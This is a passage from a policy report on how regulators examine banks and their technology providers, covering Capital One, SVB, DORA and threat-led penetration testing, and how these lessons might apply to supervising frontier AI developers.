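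The agencies answered part of this criticism by setting two thresholds. To declare a practice unsafe or unsound, which can lead to enforcement, an agency must show that the practice has caused or is likely to cause material harm. To issue a matter requiring attention, the agency needs only a reasonable expectation of such harm.

*Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026) explains how this applies to cybersecurity. Suppose a bank runs important services on an operating system that its maker no longer updates. Attackers often exploit such systems, and an attack could stop the bank from serving customers and leave it with large repair costs. The agencies note that other controls may not readily make up for this weakness, so it could justify a finding. An examiner would have a weaker case if the old system were isolated from the rest of the network and handled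 nothing important. If the bank's only fault were an outdated written policy, the examiner could probably offer only an observation.

The rule also limits what examiners can do about a failed checklist item. Examiners use InTREx partly to check whether banks comply with interagency guidelines on protecting customer information. Under the rule, failing to follow guidelines does not count as a violation of law. The agencies give the general safety and soundness guidelines as an example, and the same reasoning probably applies to the customer information guidelines. If so, an examiner could record that a bank does not meet them but could not issue a finding on that basis alone.

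The effect on small banks is harder to predict. A $2 million loss from a cyberattack would equal 10 percent of capital at a bank with $20 million in capital, but 0.01 percent at a bank with $20 billion. One critic therefore thought the rule would burden small banks more. The agencies intend to offset this by requiring more serious harm, relative to the bank's size, before they issue a finding at a low-risk bank. At riskier banks, they will use a lower threshold and may consider harm to a single business line. If examiners follow this approach, IT findings may decline most at small banks with simple systems.

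The rule still relies on examiners' judgment rather than a new checklist. The agencies refused to define "likely" or "material" with numbers, or to publish a list of prudent practices. They said examiners should decide these questions using "objective facts and sound reasoning".

Having to justify each finding in this way may make technical specialists more valuable. To show that an unpatched server could cause material financial harm, an examiner must understand how an attacker could use it, what other defenses the bank has and how much an outage would cost. A generalist who knows only that the bank failed a checklist item may struggle to make that argument. The rule is too new to have produced much evidence, and a drop in the number of findings would be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that examiners have stopped raising trivial complaints or that they are letting serious weaknesses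 pass.

### What this suggests for AI developers

The history of bank examination suggests that examiners of AI developers should have a short list of required checks, such as who can copy an unreleased model and which tests the company completed before its last release. They should ask for the test results, because almost any developer could truthfully say it tests its models for dangerous abilities. Examiners should be free to depart from the list if they record their reasons, and a senior colleague should read their work before the agency reaches a conclusion. One named official should be responsible for revising the list every few months, without waiting for several agencies to agree.

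A standard based on material financial harm would probably work poorly for supervising AI developers. Bank regulators can defend it because they mainly want to prevent bank failures and losses to the insurance fund. If criminals used an AI model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the developer might remain profitable. An agency that wanted to limit its examiners' discretion would therefore need to define material harm to the public and decide how probable a very severe harm must be before examiners can demand a change.

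## Does examining technology make banks safer?

Good staffing and procedures are worth paying for only if examinations change what happens at banks. Supervision costs billions of dollars a year and employs more than 7,000 examiners in the United States, according to *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have fairly good evidence that supervision makes banks financially safer, but very little evidence about the effects of IT examinations. The most detailed study of IT examinations found that scrutiny made some banks spend more on security, but it did not show that attackers did less damage.

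### Why the effect is hard to measure

Examiners spend the most time at the banks that worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found that companies with lower ratings (3 to 5) received two to three times as many hours of Federal Reserve supervision as highly rated ones. Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would therefore make supervision look harmful, even if it helped. Comparisons of cyber supervision probably have the same problem, because *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness* (Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues, 2026) found signs that supervisors become stricter with a bank after an attack.

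Secrecy limits who can do the research. Tarullo notes that most studies of supervision come from people affiliated with the banking agencies, who can see at least some confidential ratings. Outsiders cannot easily repeat their work.

Cyber incidents at small banks are also too rare for a study to detect modest improvements easily. *Spotting Cyber Risk before It Strikes* (Ratnadiwakara and Baker 2026) reports that typically 10 to 15 percent of banks with over $10 billion in assets have at least one incident, compared with about 2 percent of banks under $1 billion. If better examinations cut the share of small banks reporting an incident each year from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, a one-year study would need nearly 11,000 banks in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, but the FDIC supervises fewer than 3,000.

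These figures include only incidents that banks noticed and that became known. A good examination might raise the number if it led a bank to install better monitoring and discover intruders it would previously have missed.

The agencies could have learned more from their own files. In a 2015 audit of cybersecurity examinations, GAO found that the agencies did not routinely combine data on the IT weaknesses examiners identified at individual banks, so they could not readily tell which weaknesses were common or getting worse. The FDIC could later search its examination files with a tool called AlphaRex, but in 2023 it still lacked outcome measures for its IT examination program, InTREx, so it could count completed examinations but did not know whether they had made banks more secure.

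### What extra supervision does for a bank's finances

Hirtle and colleagues found a way around the problem that riskier banks get more attention. Each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks supervises the bank holding companies in its district, and the district boundaries date from 1913. In December 2014 the largest company in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets. It would have been a minor company in the New York district, where the largest had $2.6 trillion.

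Time records from 2006 to 2014 show that companies ranked among roughly the five largest in their district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. The researchers matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts and compared how they performed.

At the companies that received extra attention, the share of loans that were bad was 15 to 25 percent lower. If 4 percent of a typical company's loans were bad, its more closely supervised match would have had 3.0 to 3.4 percent. The more closely supervised companies also had steadier earnings, and the benefits were greatest in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, which is evidence against the common complaint that tough supervision holds banks back.

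Being the largest local bank may bring other advantages, such as loyal customers or weak competitors, and the study could not fully rule these out. It also measured examiners' hours rather than their skill and could not identify which of their actions helped.

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used similar time records with two further sources of variation: how much attention other banks in the district needed, and whether a bank was due for an examination that year. They estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank would reduce its chance of severe stress (failure or a rating of 4 or 5) the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. Supervisors assign the ratings themselves, which could bias this estimate, but the effects on failure alone and on low profits were similarly large.

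The same study found that concentrating on large banks increased risk at small ones. After 2008 the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half, but the share of its time spent on smaller banks fell by about half. In the study's model, risk fell at large banks and rose at small ones, and the average across all banks rose slightly. That average gives a small bank the same weight as a huge one, so the shift may still have been sensible. But the result suggests that sending most IT specialists to the largest banks increases risk at other banks, though nobody has measured that effect.

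Good supervision can increase the number of bank failures, so counting failures can be a misleading way to judge supervisors. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that during the 2007–09 financial crisis, stricter supervisors made troubled banks admit more of their losses and closed more of them sooner. This reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund, though it may also have reduced lending.

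### The few studies of cyber supervision

The closest thing to a test of IT examination comes from Europe. In March 2023 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, announced it would test how well those banks could recover from a cyberattack. All 109 banks answered a 395-item questionnaire in 2024. Supervisors visited 28 of the banks and had them show they could restore important systems from backups. The ECB kept each bank's results private and said the results would not directly affect how much capital the bank had to hold.

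Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining Digital Risk*, used confidential ECB data on 96 of these banks. They estimated each bank's expected security spending from its risks and finances, and labeled the half that fell furthest below this level "laggards". After the announcement, the laggards increased their security spending by 81 percent relative to the other banks. Laggards that received little follow-up from supervisors showed no statistically significant change.

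The raw figures for 2019–21 and 2023–24 show what the extra spending did and did not accompany:

| Change between the two periods | Laggards | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | +100% | +15% |
| Successful cyberattacks | −24% | −3% |
| Losses from attacks | −34% | −67% |
| Time to detect an incident | +11% | −26% |
| Time to recover | +42% | +56% |

Spending was the only statistically significant difference between the two groups. The laggards may have bought protection that will take years to show results, or they may have spent the money badly. Two years of data on 96 banks are too little to tell which.

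Even the effect on spending is uncertain. An earlier draft of *Disciplining Digital Risk* put it at 34 percent, less than half the later estimate. Banks selected for unusually low spending often move back toward normal anyway, and a European law on banks' digital resilience, which took effect in January 2023, may also have pushed them to spend more. The best evidence that scrutiny mattered is that low-spending banks responded weakly when supervisors mostly left them alone. However, supervisors followed up more where they found more problems, so the banks that received more scrutiny may also have had more to fix.

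Evidence on the supervision of operational and technological risks is particularly limited, according to a summary of this research on Oxford Law Blogs (2026). Cuadros-Solas and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They found that the shares of banks that had suffered cyberattacks before 2023 held up better in that year's banking crisis, apparently because stricter supervision had made those banks more prudent. This finding concerns the banks' financial strategies, not their computer security, and the attacks themselves may also have made managers more cautious.

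Better measures are becoming possible. Ratnadiwakara and Baker built a model that predicts incidents from banks' financial reports and from security ratings based on what is visible from the internet, such as how quickly a bank installs software updates. Roughly 90 percent of the large banks that the model ranked riskiest had an incident within a year. An agency could check whether its examiners' IT ratings predict incidents as well as this model does, or improve its predictions when added to it. The agency would need to compare banks of similar size, because large banks attract more attacks however well they run their systems.

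### What happened at Capital One

To make a bank safer, a supervisor must find a fault, judge how much it matters and get the bank to fix it. Statistical studies mostly measure the combined effect of these steps. Individual cases can show which step failed, although people studying them already know the outcome.

In March 2019 an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall at Capital One, a large national bank, and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank kept the data on Amazon's cloud computing service. It learned of the theft in July from an outsider's tip.

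In August 2020 the OCC fined the bank $80 million, and its criticisms went beyond the firewall. The OCC found that Capital One had not properly assessed the risks before it began moving its systems to the cloud around 2015. The bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses and had not effectively reported others to the board's audit committee. When the auditors did raise concerns, the board sometimes failed to hold managers accountable for dealing with them.

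The public knows much less about what the OCC's own examiners had noticed in the four years before the breach. Their reports are confidential, and the law that requires an inspector general to investigate costly bank failures did not apply because Capital One survived. The public therefore cannot tell whether examiners missed the weaknesses, thought them minor or spent years asking the bank to fix them. The remedy would be more skilled examiners in the first case, better judgment of priorities in the second and firmer enforcement in the third.

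The fine does show that the OCC could find serious weaknesses once it knew where to look. It also shows the danger of relying on a bank's internal auditors, as examiners often do.

### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 had little to do with IT, but the Federal Reserve released many of its confidential records on the bank, so outsiders can follow the supervisors' work unusually closely. SVB had quadrupled in size in a few years by serving technology companies. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 percent across the industry, which gave its customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

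SVB had put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The rules let it ignore most of these losses until it sold the bonds. It reported $15 billion in equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices the figure would have been about minus $3 billion. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

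Supervisors had seen problems at SVB. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. But Tarullo, who studied the released records, found that supervisors had concentrated on how the bank managed its liquidity and paid much less attention to how little liquidity it had. The records show no sign that they grasped how badly rising rates could hurt the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general thought the high credit quality of SVB's bonds had reassured them. The bonds were almost certain to be repaid, but SVB could not wait for repayment if its depositors wanted their money at once.

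The supervisors were also slow to demand repairs. In July 2022 SVB fell short of a new requirement to hold enough cash to cover 30 days of withdrawals. The supervisors apparently accepted the managers' explanation that the shortfall was "operational", and took no action. When SVB's own models gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its investments, and the supervisors were again slow to respond. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

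SVB was not unusual in this respect. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2015) reviewed the banking crises of the previous 35 years and concluded that regulators had often identified weak management before banks' capital began to fall, but had not always made the banks act in time. GAO (2024) reported that Federal Reserve and FDIC officials admitted much the same after the failures of SVB and Signature Bank, which cost the insurance fund an estimated $3.2 billion.

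For financial risks, then, supervisors' main difficulty has often been getting a known problem fixed. The same may not be true of technology, because a generalist can see from a bank's accounts that its capital is falling but may need a specialist's help to notice an insecure cloud system. A longer list of findings would not necessarily help, since supervisors' 31 findings at SVB did not make the most dangerous problem stand out.

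### Why stricter leaders may not be enough

Tarullo doubts that tougher agency leaders would be enough to prevent such failures. Leaders who want rigorous supervision tell examiners which risks to look for, and these priorities accumulate into a checklist. An examiner who covers everything on it has done what the agency asked and has some protection if the bank later fails. Pursuing a risk that isn't on the list leaves less time for those that are, and may end in an embarrassing rebuff. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank's failure seems remote and unlikely, whereas departing from their leaders' priorities hurts their careers immediately.

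This could also explain why banks complain about trivial findings while supervisors miss large risks. Examiners may write up a minor fault in a listed area to prove that they looked, then have no time to find a major one elsewhere. If so, the agencies' recent limits on findings might reduce complaints about trivial ones without helping anyone find major faults outside the listed areas.

Politics adds to the difficulty. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after large losses on such loans.

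Tarullo describes his interviews with supervisors as unscientific. The three large failures of 2023 may not be typical, because they all happened within a few weeks, after an unusually steep rise in interest rates. He agrees that supervision brings real benefits, which fits the findings of Hirtle and Eisenbach, but objects that these benefits may be too small to protect the public from a dangerous bank that complies with the rules. A study showing that extra supervisory hours reduce the average bank's bad loans may provide little evidence about how well supervision handles such a bank.

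One remedy he considers is to set deadlines for deciding whether to act on an examiner's concern and to name the officials responsible. He rejects tying examiners' pay to the market price of a bank's shares and debt, because investors cannot see the risks that examiners are supposed to find, and a bank may fail long after an examiner has left. He is more hopeful about having an agency's own AI model read banks' financial data, internal communications and past examinations and flag possible dangers. Supervisors would have to report what they did about each one.

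Such a system might help supervisors see more, and the required reports would make warnings harder to ignore. But a simpler Federal Reserve model had already flagged a possible liquidity problem at SVB, and the public record shows no follow-up. A better model would not have helped if nobody had acted on its warning.

Recording disagreements between examiners and their superiors would be an easier improvement. The official reviews of SVB often leave it unclear whether an examiner raised a valid concern and was overruled. GAO found that the OCC's procedures for escalating a concern to an enforcement action include documenting such disagreements, and that the agency generally follows them. An auditor could use these records to tell whether the agency missed a problem or decided not to act on it.

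### Measuring results with only a few firms

An agency overseeing frontier AI developers could not copy the best bank studies, because it would have perhaps five firms to compare instead of hundreds. The bank evidence suggests that it should test each of the three abilities directly. It could have a developer plant known weaknesses in a copy of its systems and count how many the examiners find. It could ask examiners to rank the weaknesses by importance, then have skilled attackers show which ones do the most damage. For each real weakness, it could record when examiners reported it and when a repeat test confirmed that the developer had fixed it. The agency would need to start these records with its first examination, because the bank agencies' experience shows that they are hard to reconstruct later.

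## How do supervisors gain access to technology companies, and can outside testers fill the gaps?

A bank accepts examination as a condition of its charter. The technology companies that banks rely on have no charter to lose, and many earn most of their money outside banking. In both respects, AI developers are more like these companies than like banks. Supervisors have needed special laws to examine the technology companies, and have often left the technical testing to private firms.

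### How American agencies examine service providers

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American supervisors examine an outsourced service as if the bank were performing it on its own premises. The FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve usually conduct these examinations together.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Significant Service Provider Examination Program* (2025) explains how the banking agencies divide the work of examining technology companies that process payments, rent out computing power or run the software that keeps customers' accounts. The agencies supervise large and complex companies, which they call significant service providers, continuously under a national plan and examine them each year. Regional offices handle the smaller companies and may examine them every two to four years, or less often. Between 2020 and 2023, the agencies carried out 55 examinations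 of 16 significant providers and about 118 examinations of regional ones.

The agencies have wide discretion over which companies to examine. They consider how many banks a company serves, how large those banks are and how easily the banks could replace it. A significant provider may have anywhere from 10 to more than 4,200 bank customers. The inspector general found the selection process highly subjective and poorly documented. The agencies were working on a scoring method to replace it, but had not finished by May 2025.

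FDIC officials also worried that banks might treat an examination as an endorsement and concentrate their business with the companies that examiners visited, which would make a failure at one of those companies more damaging. An agency that examined only some AI developers could likewise appear to endorse them.

The inspector general could not say whether the program worked, because the FDIC had never set measurable goals for it. The FDIC agreed to set them by March 31, 2026.

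### Who sees the results

Examiners send their report and the IT rating to the provider's board or senior managers. The provider's customers may see part of the report. As under the 1991 policy, they receive that part automatically only if the rating is 4 or 5. Otherwise, according to the FFIEC's *Supervision of Technology Service Providers*, a bank must ask its supervisor for it and show that the bank had a contract with the provider on the date of the examination. Anyone who discloses the report without permission faces criminal penalties.

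A bank therefore cannot consult the report while it is choosing a provider, which is when it could most easily go elsewhere. Two trade associations told the FDIC's inspector general that existing customers also struggled to get the reports, and that the reports were out of date when they arrived. In 2025 the FDIC told its regional offices to aim to answer requests within 45 days. This may speed up delivery, but the examination described in a report could still be three years old.

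Banks also rely on reviews that providers commission from outside auditors. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Supervisory Approach to Cyberattack Risks* (2015) found that many of these reviews covered controls over financial reporting, not security or confidentiality. In such a review, an auditor might confirm that a processor calculates account balances correctly without testing whether an intruder could read them.

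### What happens when a supervisor has no right of access

The NCUA, which supervises credit unions, lacks the legal authority to examine technology providers. Congress gave it temporary authority to do so during the effort to fix the year 2000 computer problem, but that authority lapsed after 2001.

Since then the NCUA has had to ask providers to agree to examinations, and it told GAO in 2015 that some providers serving only credit unions had refused. It also tried to join the bank agencies' examinations, but they did not always let it. When it learned of a weakness, it could not order the provider to fix it. It could only make recommendations and tell the credit unions, which might then cancel their contracts. This threat is weak because a small credit union has little bargaining power over the company that runs its systems. The Virginia Credit Union League quotes a later NCUA report as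 saying that vendors "typically decline examination requests" or refuse to carry out the agency's recommendations.

The disadvantage became obvious on November 26, 2023, when criminals launched a ransomware attack on a company that supplied cloud and disaster recovery services to credit unions. About 60 small credit unions with 93,000 members suffered a prolonged outage. According to the NCUA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the NCUA's Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the NCUA could not make the company explain how far the attack had spread. The bank agencies had the legal power to examine such companies, but they could not help much because this one worked mainly for credit unions and the agencies knew little about the attack.

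Credit unions reported more than 1,000 cyber incidents to the NCUA in the year to August 2024, and about 70 percent of them involved outside vendors. Those vendor-related reports came from 13 events, or roughly 54 reports per event. A single vendor failure can therefore affect many credit unions, so the 70 percent figure is a poor measure of how often vendors fail.

Credit union trade groups have opposed giving the NCUA this power. They argue that credit unions can tell the NCUA what it needs to know, and that a new examination program would raise their costs. One of these groups, NAFCU, proposes in *NCUA Third-Party Vendor Authority* that the bank agencies share their reports instead. The paper cites an NCUA estimate that about five companies control 85 percent of credit unions' data.

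Sharing information would probably work well for companies that the bank agencies already examine. It would not have helped in 2023, when the agencies had no useful information to share. A power to examine only vendors that no other agency examines would answer much of the objection about cost.

The NCUA seems to have stopped pushing for authority to examine credit unions' vendors. Doeren Mayhew's *NCUA Cybersecurity Report Released* describes the lack of this authority as perhaps the most pressing issue in an earlier NCUA report. The NCUA's *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026) still warns that credit unions may be unable to see how well their vendors protect themselves, but it does not ask Congress for that authority.

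This experience suggests that voluntary access to AI developers would be least dependable when supervisors needed it most. The developers that most need an examination may not agree to one, and a developer that does agree could withdraw its cooperation after an accident.

### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

Even a supervisor with legal authority may have to negotiate over what its examiners can see. Many banks had begun to keep data and run programs on Amazon's computers when examiners led by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in April 2019. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes the visit as the first formal examination of a cloud company.

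The examiners focused on Amazon's backup systems and its ability to keep running through a failure. *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* (Singh, 2019) relays a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon let the examiners read some documents on its own laptops but did not let them take anything away. When officials later asked for more documents, according to Banking Dive, Amazon demanded to know how they would store the material, who would see it and for how long.

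These terms make an examiner's job harder. Without copies, the examiner cannot easily ask a specialist at headquarters to check a technical claim, compare this year's document with last year's, or prove later what the company disclosed.

During the visit, an intruder was stealing Capital One's data from Amazon's servers. American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon* notes that the same examiners also supervised Capital One and apparently knew nothing of the theft. This is not strong evidence that they did poor work at Amazon, because they were there to look at backups, and the misconfigured firewall was meant to protect Capital One's part of the system.

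Cloud companies generally argue that they secure the underlying service and that customers must secure whatever they build on it. One examiner could therefore find Amazon's backups satisfactory, and another Capital One's written policies, without either checking the settings that connected the two companies' systems. AI developers and their customers divide responsibility in a similar way. A developer may thoroughly test the safeguards on its own chatbot, but a business that builds a different product on the same model may leave some of them out.

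### How the European Union chooses critical providers

The European Union chooses which companies to oversee more formally. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts technology companies under direct oversight if the financial system depends on them heavily enough. The European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly decide which companies qualify.

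ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the designation procedure. The authorities first collected the registers of technology contracts that every bank, insurer and investment firm must keep. They then worked with national supervisors to assess how much damage each provider's failure would cause, whether its customers used it for important functions and how easily they could replace it. Finally, they notified the companies they considered critical and gave them a chance to object.

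On November 18, 2025, the authorities published a list of 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* says the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data center operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

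The registers let European officials trace which firms depend on which provider, while the FDIC was still assembling a full inventory of its banks' providers as recently as April 2025. The European procedure also produces a public result that a company can contest, whereas American examiners choose in private.

Joint examination teams carry out the oversight. They combine staff from the European authorities and national supervisors, so a team can include people who already know a provider's largest customers. PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the authorities had set up the teams by the end of 2025, named the European Banking Authority as lead overseer for all 19 companies and drafted plans for 2026. Starting in 2026, the companies pay for this oversight through fees that DORA ties to each company's revenue.

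This arrangement partly solves the staffing problem that delayed the FDIC's examinations of regional providers, because the European teams have their own funding. But many team members are on loan from national supervisors, who could want them back in a busy year.

The most informative public result of 2026 covers incidents rather than individual providers. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. Almost a third began with a failure at another organization, and two-thirds caused little or no disruption to customers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Countries and industries still reported incidents inconsistently, but the figures give the authorities a baseline. They will need several more years of data to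 tell whether oversight has reduced failures at the 19 companies.

The authorities can demand information, inspect a company's premises and recommend changes. They can impose daily penalties on a company that withholds information, but a company may reject a recommendation if it explains why. The authorities can then publicize its refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. That would be a drastic step against a cloud company on which hundreds of banks depend, so the threat may not be very credible.

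Supervisors also have difficulty overseeing companies based abroad. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control European officials would have over American cloud companies, even though the Dora list names some of their European subsidiaries. To inspect a site outside the European Union, the authorities need the company's consent, and the host country must not object. European supervisors would face the same obstacle with an American AI developer that kept its models and engineers in California.

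DORA may soon cover such developers directly. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported on December 3 that officials at a meeting in Paris expected specialist AI companies to come under the regime as financial firms grow more dependent on them. Google, a frontier AI developer, is already on the list because of its cloud business. But DORA exists to keep financial services running, so overseers would ask what happens to banks if a model becomes unavailable, and would have much less reason to ask whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

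### The British version

Britain gave its regulators stronger powers but took longer to use them. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the company's services to financial firms and give it binding directions. Their rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a parliamentary committee criticized the delay.

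| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the companies | Three banking agencies | Three European authorities | The Treasury, with advice from regulators |
| Main tools | Examinations, ratings and findings | Inspections and recommendations, with penalties for withholding information | Rules and binding directions |
| Large companies covered | 16 examined in 2020–23 | 19 designated in November 2025 | None by January 2026 |

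Leaving the decision to a minister gives it democratic authority. It also means that regulators may have rules and staff in place but nobody to supervise. American agencies can begin an examination without waiting for a public designation, which is faster but makes their choices harder to challenge.

### Hiring attackers to test a bank

A supervisor cannot tell whether a company's defenses work from access to its offices and documents alone. In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, a program in which private security specialists attack a financial firm's live systems with the firm's permission. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms, normally at least once every three years.

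The method is called threat-led penetration testing. In an ordinary penetration test, a specialist looks for ways into a particular system. In a threat-led test, the specialists imitate criminals or spies who might realistically attack that firm, and use any route those attackers might use. The European version has four main steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preparation | A few people at the bank choose the important functions to test and hire the testers. The supervisor approves the scope. |
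| Intelligence | Specialists study who might attack the bank and how, and write realistic scenarios. |
| Attack | Testers try to carry out the scenarios for at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders do not know about the test. |
| Closure | Testers and defenders replay the attack together. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses and gives it to the supervisor. |

Suppose a bank chooses to test the system that releases large payments. The intelligence specialists might find that criminals have been calling the help desks of similar banks and pretending to be employees who have forgotten their passwords. The testers would make the same calls. If one succeeded, they would use the new password to enter the network and try to reach the payment system. They would stop before sending any money, and the few people who knew about the test could halt it if it threatened to disrupt the bank.

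The bank chooses and pays the testers, which gives them a reason to please it. Several safeguards limit this risk. CBEST testers need accreditation, and the supervisor follows the test and sees the results. DORA requires testers to meet standards of skill and reputation. Under DORA, the largest banks must use outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff if they bring in outsiders for at least every third test. The result is also fairly hard to disguise because it is clear whether the testers reached the payment system.

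The Bank of England publishes summaries of CBEST test findings without naming firms. Most of the recurring weaknesses are basic. Firms had not updated or properly configured some systems, and had weak passwords or gave too many people powerful accounts. They had not separated their networks well enough to contain an intruder, they were slow to notice unusual activity, and testers could trick some of their employees.

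Most bank examiners already ask about these matters, but a test can expose a false or overconfident answer, such as a reflexive "yes" on a questionnaire. For example, a bank may have a good password policy that its help desk ignores. However, the summaries do not show that tested firms later suffer fewer attacks. A failed test attack also proves only that one team could not get in by the routes it tried in the time it had.

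A test attack on a cloud company's live systems could harm customers that never agreed to it. When there is such a risk, DORA allows the provider to hire the testers itself and run one pooled test for several financial firms, with one of those firms directing it.

Outside testing lets a few officials oversee many tests, since private firms supply most of the labor. Those officials still need technical skill. If they cannot tell an important system from a minor one, the bank can steer the testers toward an easy target. Similarly, an agency that relied on outside specialists to try to steal an AI developer's models or get around the models' safeguards would have to know enough to reject a weak test plan.

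### When a bank pays the people who review it

Supervisors have had worse results when they relied on paid outsiders for judgments that were harder to check. In 2011 American agencies found that large mortgage companies had foreclosed on homes using faulty paperwork, some of it signed by employees who had not read it. The agencies ordered the companies to hire independent consultants to examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who deserved compensation. The companies chose and paid the consultants, and the agencies approved the choices.

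In January 2013 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ended most of the reviews before the consultants had finished. By then the consultants had collected nearly $2 billion, and borrowers had received nothing. The agencies instead had the companies pay about $3.9 billion directly to borrowers, who were sorted into broad categories rather than individually assessed for harm. The GAO concluded that year that the agencies' guidance had been too broad and that they had done too little to check whether consultants were applying it consistently.

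The foreclosure reviews are better evidence of poor planning than of bias. The consultants had to read huge numbers of complicated files under unclear instructions, and might have struggled even if the government had paid them. But their fees grew with the amount of work, so they had little financial reason to ask for a simpler method.

A New York case provides clearer evidence of bias. In 2014 the state's financial regulator found that the consulting firm PwC, under pressure from a Japanese bank, had softened a report to regulators about the bank's dealings with countries under sanctions. PwC paid $25 million and agreed to stay out of some consulting work in New York for two years.

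British regulators reduce this risk by controlling who does the review. They can order a report on a firm by a "skilled person", and may either approve the firm's choice of reviewer or appoint one themselves. A reviewer the regulator appoints has more reason to impress the regulator than the firm, even though the firm pays.

This suggests that an agency could let AI developers pay for outside testing if the agency chose the testers, agreed on the questions in advance and received the raw results at the same time as the developer. A developer should not see a draft before the agency does and suggest changes in private. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest that remains when developers pay, but the agency would have to secure that funding every year.

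### Can supervisors keep a secret?

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what examiners take away, because a supervisor's own systems can be breached. In February 2025 the OCC learned that an intruder had been using an administrator's account to read its employees' email. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which the OCC used in its examinations, and in April it told Congress that the breach was a major security incident. Bloomberg reported that the intruder had been able to read the mail of about 100 officials for more than a year and had gained access to roughly 150,000 messages.

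The acting head of the OCC blamed the breach on long-standing weaknesses in the agency's organization and ordered a review. The breach was especially embarrassing because the OCC had fined Capital One over the bank's security. JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest American banks, stopped sending the OCC some information electronically while they assessed the risk. Banks must ordinarily give supervisors the information they request, so even a temporary interruption shows how quickly a supervisor's poor security can reduce its access.

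Amazon's questions in 2019 about storage and access therefore look more reasonable now than they may have at the time. An AI developer would have even more reason to ask them, because someone who stole a complete copy of its model could run it, rather than just learn about weaknesses as they would from an examiner's notes on a bank.

An agency could reduce this danger by examining models and other highly sensitive files on the developer's premises and keeping no copies, so that a thief who broke into the agency's systems would not find the model there. The agency would still need its own records for auditors to check. The developer could store the files that examiners had used, while the agency kept its notes and a digital fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. The agency could then prove years later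 that a stored file was the one its examiners had used.

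## How are supervisors captured, and does a shortage of expertise make it worse?

A supervisor with legal access and capable staff may still go easy on a firm. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) defines regulatory capture as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of something the interested parties did. This definition covers a bribe or a promised job, but supervisors can also gradually adopt a firm's outlook without anyone at the firm trying to influence them.

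Careers, familiarity and dependence can each cause this drift. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank may avoid annoying it. One who sees the same managers every day may come to share their assumptions. And one who needs a bank's staff to explain its systems has little basis for disagreeing with what they say. The cause matters because a ban on taking jobs at banks would not help an examiner who cannot follow the bank's explanations.

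### Do examiners go easy on future employers?

Economists have two explanations for why banks hire examiners. The "quid pro quo" explanation, which is what people usually suspect, is that an examiner overlooks a bank's faults and the bank later gives the examiner a job in return. The "regulatory schooling" explanation is that banks want strict examiners, who know what supervisors look for and can help a bank satisfy them. If banks mainly pay for that knowledge, ambitious examiners gain by being thorough, but they may also want the rules to stay complicated because they profit from knowing them.

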